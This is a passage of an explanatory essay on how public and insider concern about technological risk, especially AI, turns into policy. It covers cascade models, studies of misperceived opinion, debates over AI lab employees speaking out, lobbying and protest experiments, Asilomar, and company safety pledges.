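If a demonstration of the technology makes concern look more reasonable and lowers every positive threshold by one, the thresholds become 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and all ten members eventually speak. All ten also eventually speak if there is no demonstration but the member at 9 decides to speak regardless of what anyone else does. Two members then speak at the start, which is enough for the two at 2 to join, and the rest follow.

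| Members who have spoken | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Demonstration lowers positive thresholds by one | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Member at 9 speaks regardless | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

An observer who knows only that ten members are calling for a law can't tell which of these happened. The order in which they spoke is more informative, because the most reluctant member speaks last in the demonstration case and first in the other. To use this evidence, the observer has to know beforehand who was reluctant.

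Sometimes neither a demonstration nor an outspoken member is enough alone, but the two together are. If the two members who needed two colleagues to speak first had each needed three, only one member would have spoken with the demonstration alone and only two with the outspoken member alone, but all ten would have spoken with both.

In the original committee, the equation also has a solution at r = 1, where all ten members speak. Each member then has nine colleagues who are also speaking, which is enough even for the member whose threshold is 9. They could therefore keep speaking after the demonstration's effect on their thresholds has worn off, provided that they need no more colleagues speaking to continue than to start. This may be why a brief shock sometimes has lasting effects. Battiston and colleagues used a politician's statement to raise demand for intervention, and the increase faded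 within about two months, but their participants answered a survey individually and had no colleagues with whom to exchange encouragement.

This account assumes that people become more willing to act when others do, which isn't always true. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019) asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join a march for democracy and how many others they expected to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random group how many fellow students planned to attend. Students who learned that more people planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, perhaps because they felt less needed. A legislator might likewise leave a risky subject to colleagues who have already taken it up.

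### Evidence that people misjudge one another

The best-known study of a real cascade is Susanne Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), which examined five cycles of the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, in communist East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. Several thousand people marched on 25 September 1989, about 70,000 on 9 October and several hundred thousand on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall opened. Lohmann argued that onlookers used turnout to judge how many of their fellow citizens opposed the regime. In her view, they learned little from committed dissidents, who would have marched anyway, and more from people who looked ordinary and moderate.

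We can't tell from the Leipzig protests how much of their growth came from people encouraging one another. The security forces let the marchers pass on 9 October, so anyone deciding whether to come the next Monday knew both that the crowd had grown and that the state had not fired on it. In the committee example, this would be like members' thresholds falling while the number of speakers rose. Hungary had also opened its border to East Germans in September, and the Soviet Union showed no wish to intervene.

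Experiments can change what people believe about others without changing the rest of their situation. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, and gathered them in groups of about thirty from the same area. The men said privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room supported this. The average guess was 63 per cent, but 87 per cent of the men supported it.

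The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among men who had heard the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. Three to five months later, the wives of informed men were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (16 per cent against 6) and to have interviewed for one (6 per cent against 1). The difference in how many wives worked outside the home was too small to distinguish from chance. As with concern and statutes, the effect was weaker at the later steps between opinion and outcome.

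The same mechanism can release views that most people would rather keep suppressed. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin asked several hundred people in strongly Republican states whether they would authorise a donation to a group opposed to immigration. Some could answer anonymously, while others learned that a researcher might contact them about their answer. In *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), they report that 54 per cent of the anonymous group authorised the donation, but only 34 per cent of the other group did. The gap disappeared among people who had first read a forecast that Trump was certain to win their state. It was also absent when the researchers repeated the experiment after the election without the forecast. Anonymous giving did not rise, which suggests that people had become more willing to reveal the view rather than more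 likely to hold it.

People also greatly misjudge public opinion on climate policy, a subject closer to technology risk. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality*, surveyed 6,119 Americans about policies such as a carbon tax and a switch to renewable electricity. Between 66 and 80 per cent supported each policy, but people guessed on average that only 37 to 43 per cent did. People who have no idea tend to guess near 50 per cent, which could account for part of the error but wouldn't explain why the average guess was below half. The survey did not test whether correcting the error would lead anyone to speak up, and people can tell an interviewer they support a carbon tax without caring much about it.

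Politicians misjudge public opinion as well. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 American state politicians how their constituents felt about nine issues, including gun control, and compared the answers with estimates of opinion in each district. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and Republicans erred most. Broockman and Skovron suspect this is because Republican voters contacted legislators more often in those years. If so, a well-organised minority can make a popular proposal look risky to support, and a letter-writing campaign could make politicians' view of public opinion more accurate or less.

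Showing politicians polls may not correct their misperceptions of public opinion. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter tried this in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offering 2,346 legislators a website with figures on their own constituents' opinions. Only 11 per cent looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards. The men in Riyadh, by contrast, received a single figure about people sitting in the same room. Politicians have other sources of information about voters and may have good reason to distrust a poll, particularly on subjects where few voters have firm opinions.

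### When repetition passes for evidence

A preference cascade reveals views that people already hold, whereas an availability cascade can spread a new belief through repetition alone. Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the latter in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). The name refers to the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily one can recall an example, such as a widely reported scare.

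Kuran and Sunstein identified two processes that reinforce each other. People who know little about a risk take other people's alarm as evidence of danger. People who have doubts keep quiet so as not to seem callous or ignorant, which makes the alarm look unanimous. Activists, companies and politicians who understand this can set off a cascade deliberately. Officials then face a public demand for action and may spend heavily on a minor danger.

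One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported an environmental group's estimate of the cancer risk to children. Parents threw apples away, schools stopped serving them, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from use on food within months. Kuran and Sunstein thought the alarm was far out of proportion to the evidence. But the Environmental Protection Agency had already begun to act against Alar and continued to regard it as a probable human carcinogen, so a cascade can exaggerate a risk that has some basis in evidence.

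The number of people making a claim is weak evidence when they learned it from one another. Suppose ten experts study a technology separately, and each has a 70 per cent chance of correctly judging whether it is dangerous. If danger and safety were equally likely at the start and all ten say it is dangerous, the probability that they are right is above 99.9 per cent. If only two studied it and the other eight repeated what they heard, the probability is 84 per cent. A legislator who hears ten warnings can't tell which situation applies without asking each expert what they knew before the others spoke.

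A preference cascade does not show that the newly popular view is correct. At best, it shows that many people already held the view, and even that becomes doubtful once the dissenters have won, because people who disagree with them then have a reason to pretend to agree. Anonymous surveys taken before and after the cascade can help show whether people revealed their views or changed them. If private concern was already high, people were probably revealing it. If it rose along with the publicity, either repetition or new evidence changed their minds. Neither result is evidence that the view is wrong, because a true warning can also spread by repetition.

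### The dispute over silence in AI laboratories

In 2025, people who feared that AI could cause human extinction argued about whether colleagues were hiding the same fear. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, argued for candour that summer. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The boldest answer was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. If Soares's account is accurate, the advocates were hiding a view their listener already held.

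His main evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he and Eliezer Yudkowsky had written and were about to publish. Of roughly seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few famous strangers answered, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it in public. Preference falsification would produce this pattern, though politeness to an author would too.

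Soares also disagreed with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid, because legislators who hear that a technology could kill everyone will not believe it if the proposed remedy is an annual report. He conceded that the bill's failure could not settle the matter. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* agreed that nobody should sound ashamed of a belief, but warned that treating it as obvious can alienate a listener who has never considered it.

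That September, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual (the pen name of Samuel Buteau) and Bagiński addressed people who had joined an AI company to make AI safer but privately wanted a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at most intellectual work. They urged these employees to say publicly that they would prefer a ban to the current race, and to press their employers to promise not to punish anyone for saying so. They also asked outsiders to praise researchers who join an AI company and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of those who join and stay silent.

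Ishual and Bagiński's argument depends on what people know about one another. They compared the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory puzzle in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, while any of them can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who doubts the others goes after the rabbit, even if everyone would prefer the stag. In their view, an international agreement is like the stag, and employees who keep quiet make everyone else doubt that anyone would join. Buteau also reconstructed conversations with friends who feared losing face with colleagues or even being fired.

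Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, disagreed in the replies to the post. He thought a ban had almost no chance politically and that governments would probably implement it badly, so he would rather advocate something more achievable. He would be surprised if more than fifty AI lab employees, out of thousands, made such a statement. Even if half of all safety staff did, he expected that many of the rest would sincerely disagree and outsiders would still see a divided profession. Famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton had already given the warning.

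He also expected that speaking out would either go unnoticed or lead managers to regard safety researchers as troublemakers, which would make it harder to win arguments about how the company builds its models. He did not expect companies to fire people for it, since that would create martyrs. To change opinion within a laboratory, he suggested circulating a memo or posting striking examples of AI misbehaviour in popular internal channels.

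Soares replied that people in government notice what laboratory staff leave unsaid. A company that says AI carries risks could be seeking money or favourable rules, but an employee who says "please stop all of us, including me" is harder to dismiss. He thought even a dozen respected people in one laboratory could change what their colleagues felt able to say. He agreed that for a little-known researcher, arguing honestly inside the company was probably worth even more than a public statement.

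Nanda and Soares disagree partly about which group to count when applying thresholds. Twelve people are 0.4 per cent of a company of 3,000, but 40 per cent of a team of thirty. If researchers are influenced mainly by their immediate colleagues, a dozen people on one team could start a chain that fifty scattered across the industry could not. Nanda's point about sincere disagreement is harder to answer, because someone who opposes a ban has no hidden support to reveal. However many colleagues speak, the chain stops when no one who agrees is left to join.

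Both kinds of employee replied to the post. A person working on AI capabilities at Anthropic favoured a worldwide moratorium lasting decades, and reported saying such things at work without much social penalty. A person doing similar work at OpenAI opposed any pause on AGI but would support a ban on dangerous superintelligence. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly that, in hindsight, often had no concrete basis. If that experience is common, employees could be overestimating the risk of speaking as well as underestimating how many colleagues agree. But people who comment publicly on such a post are among the least reluctant to speak, so their replies are weak evidence of how many others are silent or why.

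In two other cases, it is similarly unclear whether speaking out caused what followed. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two current employees publicly confirmed some of his claims, according to Fortune (2026), but they may have been ready to speak anyway. Participants in the 2025 exchange disagreed about whether candour or ChatGPT itself had changed minds in Washington in 2023.

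Several people objected to the proposed treatment of those who stay silent. One commenter called it a threat, and another predicted that it would push researchers into statements more extreme than their views. The authors answered that they did not want anyone to feign a belief, and that withholding admiration is not a punishment. But if a researcher loses friends by staying silent, a public statement no longer reveals much about what that researcher believes. In Kuran's account, pressure to join the dissenters distorts speech just as pressure to support the authorities does.

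An anonymous survey could avoid both pressures. Researchers would ask laboratory staff whether they favour a ban and how many of their colleagues they think favour one. If the guesses were too low, the researchers could tell a random half of the staff the true figure, as in Riyadh, and then see which half was more willing to sign a public statement.

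## What insiders change in governments and laboratories

People who worry about a technology can act without speaking publicly. They can brief officials, draft text for them, take a job in an agency, or argue with their own managers.

### Getting a meeting

Anyone who wants to influence an official first needs some of the official's time. According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, legislators favour visitors who can offer electoral support, including campaign money, or useful policy information. Companies often have plenty of both. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

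Donors and legislators may meet because they already agree, so counting their meetings can't show that money buys access. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, used a field experiment to separate the two explanations. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, an American liberal group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. In each district, about a dozen of the group's members who had given money to political campaigns agreed to attend. CREDO described them as donors in its emails to 64 randomly chosen offices and as constituents in its emails to the other 127. Neither version said that they had given money to the legislator being asked for a meeting.

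Mentioning donations mainly raised the rank of the person who met the group. A member of Congress or a chief of staff met 12.5 per cent of the groups described as donors, but only 2.4 per cent of those described as constituents. These percentages represent just eight and three meetings, though chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred trials. The share of groups that met anyone differed much less, at 48 per cent for donors and 43 per cent for constituents.

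The experiment offers little evidence about what happens after the meeting. Only nine legislators added their names to the bill during the study, the same proportion from each group, and Congress never voted on it.

### Helping officials who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already support them, which is odd if their job is to change minds or buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) suggests that they do this because legislators care about many issues but have too few staff to pursue them all. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue can supply analysis, draft amendments, speeches and news of how colleagues intend to vote. This help, called a legislative subsidy, lets legislators do more to pursue a goal they share with the lobbyist, without changing what they want.

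In Hall and Deardorff's model, an office divides limited effort between the lobbyist's issue and everything else. Suppose an office has 40 staff hours a week and spends ten on AI. A lobbyist gives it a finished AI speech that would have taken ten hours to write. The office now has the equivalent of 50 hours, but if its priorities stay the same, it will spend only 12.5 of them on AI and use the other 7.5 hours it saved on other work.

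Hall and Deardorff think that lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, where the lobbyist's help grows with the office's own effort. If the lobbyist adds an hour of work for every hour the staff spend on AI, ten hours of staff time produce twenty hours of work. This makes AI a better use of the staff's time, so the office may also move hours to it from other subjects.

The model predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those who can get more done, such as committee leaders. They will ignore opponents and seldom approach the undecided. The model also explains why legislators welcome research groups that have no money or voters to offer.

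This kind of subsidy acts directly on the policy agenda, but it works only if an official already cares about the risk. If no official does, a demonstration or public campaign may be needed to win over the first ally.

### Four lobbying trials that found no effect

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether expert information from lobbyists wins legislators' support. They worked with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In the first trial, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern met legislators to discuss bills on veterans' affairs. In the other trials, college representatives sent legislators research on education funding and asked them to support it on Twitter.

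| Trial | Form of contact | Measure of support | Support without lobbying | Support with lobbying | Adjusted effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | Meeting | Co-sponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Email | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 |
| Trade association president, 2018 | Email | Tweet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

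None of these effects is distinguishable from zero, and the first three trials are precise enough that an average gain above about three points is unlikely.

In the first trial, a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to a different group of legislators. They co-sponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills they heard about, compared with 16.3 per cent. Part of this difference arose because the staff member had, by chance, presented two popular bills unusually often. Adjusting for this reduces the gain to 4.0 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. An earlier experiment with the same staff member had found a gain of about five points. Camp and colleagues may therefore be right that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists, but the evidence for it in this trial is weak.

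These trials measured the effect of adding one more briefing to an existing relationship. All three lobbyists were already well connected in the legislature, and legislators in the comparison groups could know them just as well. The trials therefore could not show whether years of acquaintance had made all the legislators more receptive.

The trials also left out some of the people who matter most to a lobbyist. The college lobbyist insisted on contacting certain party leaders regardless of the random assignment, so the researchers excluded them, and the 2018 trial excluded party leaders and important committee members. The bills were mostly written by the time the trials began, so Camp and colleagues could not test whether lobbyists influence drafting or the choice of subjects. Random selection also sends lobbyists to many legislators who are not allies, and Hall and Deardorff would expect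 lobbying to have little effect on them. The results are evidence against the idea that expert information sways the average legislator late in the process, but the trials barely test the theory of legislative subsidy.

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients evidently valued the connection, but the amount they paid does not measure how much it changed policy.

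### When experts in several countries agree

Some insiders matter because they give many governments the same diagnosis. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas described epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. Haas argued that officials turn to such people when unsure what is happening or which option would serve their own interests. If members of the same community advise several governments, those governments may enter negotiations already close to agreement.

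Haas had developed the idea by studying pollution in the Mediterranean, where coastal states agreed on a joint plan in 1975. Marine scientists and ecologists worked with the United Nations Environment Programme, and some gained posts or influence in their national governments. Haas found that those governments came to support the plan more strongly than others did. One was Algeria's, which had earlier seen pollution control as a threat to the country's development. But a government that is becoming more concerned about pollution is also more likely to appoint ecologists, so the ecologists' influence could have been a result of the government's support as well as a cause of it.

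Leicht writes in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that something similar happened with AI in 2023. Politicians knew they understood little about AI and wanted someone to explain it. The experts who explained it could also raise their own concerns about safety. Leicht credits repeated meetings of this kind with persuading Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, to set up an AI safety institute and host an international summit.

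Leicht thinks this approach has since stopped working in the leading AI countries. Politicians now believe they understand the subject, whether or not they do, and an aide can quickly find out which side a visiting expert took in an earlier political fight. Expert advice is also less persuasive when equally qualified people contradict it, as scientists who argued for a nuclear test ban discovered.

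### Asilomar and the fight in Cambridge

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium might end up carrying genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee. NIH did so that October.

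About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions matched to its estimated danger. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed laboratories, and others were biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the programme. On 23 June 1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines based on this approach for the research it funded.

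Within two years of the letter, scientists had turned their concern into federal rules without a new statute. They identified the problem, designed the remedy and advised the agency that adopted it. They could also stop the experiments while they argued about what to do.

That same summer, people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, disputed whether scientists should decide. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier permitted experiments, and several of its scientists objected, including the biologists George Wald and Ruth Hubbard. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for the day NIH issued its guidelines. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier work, which it later extended. The city also appointed a review board of residents.

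The board listened to experts from both sides for months. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additional safeguards, and the council enacted the recommendation in February. The residents had accepted most of the scientists' technical judgement but not their claim to decide alone. The public fight changed who supervised the experiments more than it changed the experiments themselves. NIH could impose its guidelines only on institutions that took its money, but the ordinance applied to recombinant DNA research throughout the city.

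Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977. Many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. NIH loosened its guidelines over the following years as fears receded, but Cambridge still has its ordinance and a city committee to oversee it.

### Placing staff

Advocates can also help put people with relevant expertise on an official's staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit founded in 2022, places AI and biotechnology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Talos fellowship trains and places people in European AI policy.

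An office that hosts an externally funded fellow gets a full-time specialist at little or no cost, which is nearly a pure legislative subsidy. This arrangement also raises the question of whom the fellow serves. In October 2023 Politico reported that fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, were working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that this drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Horizon maintained that fellows answer to the offices where they work.

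The number of fellows placed is a poor measure of their influence, because an office that asks for an AI specialist is probably already interested in AI. A fellow may still affect how well the office pursues that interest, or may stay in government and move into a post with more authority.

### Private advising in France

*The invisible side of AI governance* (Charbel-Raphael, 2026) describes private advising in unusual detail. Charbel-Raphael, who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), estimates that 70 per cent of its work consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker.

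When he began, he would bring an urgent message to a meeting and deliver it regardless of what the official wanted to discuss. He now calls this approach "the bazooka". He thinks it can work in a parliament, where an advocate has hundreds of members to try, but is dangerous in a ministry where only three or four people matter and they all know one another. His alternative is to find out what an official is working on and help with that. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the adviser's own concern.

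One of his examples is a report on "red lines" for AI that a UNESCO working group was drafting. The draft covered ways people might misuse AI but had almost nothing on dangerous behaviour by AI systems themselves. CeSIA objected and wrote a section on the subject, which the group added. CeSIA also helped add questions about whistleblowers and risk thresholds to a questionnaire that AI companies use to report under a G7 agreement.

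Charbel-Raphael prefers the executive branch in France because the European Union's AI Act has left the French parliament little to decide about AI. The president's office sets the general direction, while the prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what France's AI safety institute does and which positions France takes abroad. Ministers rely on personal staffs known as cabinets, whose role *Ministerial Cabinets* (Achin and Dulong, 2022) describes as opaque. He would rather convince two or three of these advisers than a whole parliament. He accepts that legislators matter more in Britain, where prime ministers come from Parliament and ordinary members can put pressure on the government.

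His account drew several objections, including some he raised himself. One is that outsiders can't verify who caused what. He opened with a long list of AI policy decisions that he attributed to insiders, then added that CeSIA had not been involved in most of them. A reader who works on AI policy in France doubted that CeSIA had caused even the results he partly credited to it. A colleague suggested that public pressure had created the opportunities that insiders used. He partly agreed, but answered that someone still had to use them. Comparing drafts could confirm CeSIA's contribution to the UNESCO report, but most of the other claims depend on statements from people with an interest in who gets credit.

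The same reader pointed out that nobody corrects bad private advice. A weak public report attracts criticism, but an official who reads a weak memo can quietly decide that the whole subject is a waste of time. If only a few officials matter, one careless adviser can spoil access for everyone else.

Charbel-Raphael expects insiders to lose most of their access when a government loses an election, while laws and public support last longer.

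Another objection is that advisers tend to stay within accepted opinion. Charbel-Raphael judges his success partly by how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, replied that officials adopt language they already find acceptable. An adviser who never proposed anything unfamiliar could therefore score very well on this measure. Charbel-Raphael takes the criticism seriously and says that advisers must at some point state what they really believe or risk becoming sycophants. By his account, about ten organisations once sent an international consultation a joint text that named no specific AI risk, because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks before declining to sign.

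### Briefing lawmakers in Britain

ControlAI meets privately with British lawmakers and asks them to publicly support a statement that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and that Britain should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Charbel-Raphael reports that its staff had briefed more than 70 lawmakers by their first published account and more than 140 by their second. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two houses of Parliament had supported the statement.

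These signatures are easy to check, unlike CeSIA's private memos, and could help start a preference cascade. But ControlAI had no comparison group, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse. Some signatories are unelected members of the House of Lords.

The statement also asked for something that the governing Labour Party had promised in its 2024 election manifesto, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill to do it. ControlAI had shown that many parliamentarians could endorse a warning about superintelligence without being treated as extreme, but it had not yet obtained a rule. Charbel-Raphael adds that people with real power generally cannot sign such statements, so a long list of names may include few of the people who would have to act.

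### What staff have won inside AI companies

Employees have better access to a company's leaders than lobbyists have to ministers, and a company that depends on scarce experts has reason to keep them happy. But its leaders can usually reverse a concession without outside approval.

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's contract to analyse drone video for the US military. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The employees had won a formal commitment that lasted nearly seven years, until Google removed it in February 2025, but they could not stop other companies from taking such work.

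In July 2023 OpenAI created a safety team to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. The same month, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing their shares in the company. Within days of this publicity, OpenAI released former employees from those terms, which private complaints had apparently failed to achieve.

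Anthropic is a harder test, because safety was its stated reason for being founded and its restraint was a written policy. In September 2023 it promised to pause development of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. A rule like this helps safety staff because colleagues who want to go faster have to justify breaking it. Under this policy, Anthropic introduced stricter security and safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons.

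Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and those who stopped would be less able to do useful safety research. The new policy relies instead on published plans for improving safety and regular risk reports.

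The pledge had lasted 29 months, and Anthropic is not publicly known to have paused development because of it. The pledge's removal shows that a voluntary commitment is least secure when keeping it would require the greatest sacrifice. It does not prove that safety staff lost an argument, since someone very worried about AI could sincerely accept the company's reasoning.

Anthropic's argument resembles the stag hunt that Ishual and Bagiński described, since a company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to continue too. Employees can't remove that reason by persuading their own managers, because it depends on what other companies do. The biologists at Asilomar had less of this problem because NIH funded much of the research in question and could hold everyone it funded to the same guidelines. An American laboratory that followed the guidelines therefore had less reason to fear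 falling behind one that did not.

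## What protests and public campaigns change

A law can bind every AI company in a country, unlike one company's pledge. People who want such a law but have no private access to officials can try a public campaign.

A campaign could influence an official in several ways. Constituents who give up a Saturday to march may also choose a candidate on that issue. Reporters can film the crowd on a slow news day, which brings the issue coverage. An official who could have quietly ignored the problem now has to defend ignoring it. The campaign also recruits people into organisations that keep contacting officials after the coverage ends.

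A group can signal that votes are at stake without gathering a crowd. In October 2026 the American group Guardrails Action sent candidates a letter with its demands for AI safety rules. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported that candidates who refused would face "active, mobilized opposition". A threat like this works only if candidates believe the group can deliver votes, which a large march can help to show.

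### Four studies of cause and effect

Protests tend to be largest where people already agree with them, so a big march followed by a supportive vote in the same district is weak evidence that the march influenced the vote. Four studies address this problem, two by randomising what politicians saw or received and two partly by using variation in the weather.

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters gain influence by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. In *Demonstrating Power*, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave (2017) tested this idea by showing Belgian national and regional politicians television news reports of a demonstration. They edited the reports to vary how respectable, united, numerous and determined the protesters looked. Numbers and unity had the most consistent effects. Politicians who saw a large or united crowd attached more importance to the issue,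 moved closer to the protesters' position and were more inclined to act. Politicians' existing views mattered much more, but did not noticeably change how strongly they responded to the crowd.

The experiment mainly compared kinds of protest, and it measured beliefs and intentions right after a short film. A technical risk makes both persuasive qualities harder to achieve, because few people march about a danger they have never experienced, and those who do may disagree about what it is. But many politicians have no settled opinion about AI, which could make them easier to persuade than on a familiar subject. The Belgian results can't show whether this openness outweighs the difficulties.

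In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would receive emails from supporters of a bill on smoke-free workplaces, then measured votes rather than intentions. The emails raised support for the bill by roughly 20 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. In a similar trial in Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole later found that phone calls from constituents made legislators about 12 points more likely to vote for a bill against school bullying. Camp and colleagues found no such effect when professional lobbyists approached legislators, so messages from voters may influence legislators in a way that expert information does not.

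New Hampshire is an unusually easy place for constituents to be heard. Members of its lower house represent only about 3,300 people each and earn $100 a year, while members of Congress have staff who sort thousands of messages. Workplace smoking was also a familiar issue, and a bill on it was ready for a vote. Emails about AI could have a similar effect on a close vote over a clear proposal, but only if the legislature schedules one.

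The best evidence that rallies build lasting organisations comes from the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, which held rallies in more than 500 places on 15 April 2009. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) compared counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with counties that had been equally likely to have rain but stayed dry. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. In the dry counties, the movement was stronger in later months, more residents came to share its views, and Republicans did better in the elections of November 2010. Members of Congress from those counties also voted more conservatively. The estimates imply that each additional protester led to between seven and fourteen additional Republican votes.

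A protester has only one vote, so most of that effect must have come through people the protesters recruited or persuaded. Weather is an imperfect substitute for random assignment, and Jonathan Mellon's *Rain, Rain, Go Away* lists nearly two hundred other things it affects that could bias such comparisons. But it is hard to see how rain on one April day would change votes a year and a half later except through the rallies. The result carries over poorly to a technical risk because the politics differ. The Tea Party worked within one of the two main parties, on a subject that party already cared about, in a year when the other party held the presidency. A movement against an AI risk has no such party to strengthen.

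In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, Omar Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties near nonviolent protests. Nonviolent activism also increased news coverage and congressional speech about civil rights, particularly when the police or white mobs attacked the protesters. When protesters used violence, the coverage and speeches shifted to crime and public order. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, to estimate that violent protest moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election.

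Of the four studies, Wasow's deals most directly with the policy agenda. It suggests that a campaign influences both which problem officials see and how much attention they give it. However, peaceful civil rights marchers gained much of their sympathy from pictures of people being beaten for demanding rights that others already had. A protest outside an AI company produces no comparable pictures, and most of the people the protesters hope to protect have not yet been harmed.

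### The ban on nuclear tests in the air

Campaigns against nuclear weapons offer weaker evidence that campaigning caused change, but they addressed something closer to a technical risk. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted, and radioactive debris fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September. A Japanese newspaper broke the story two weeks after the test. On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and by 1955 more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

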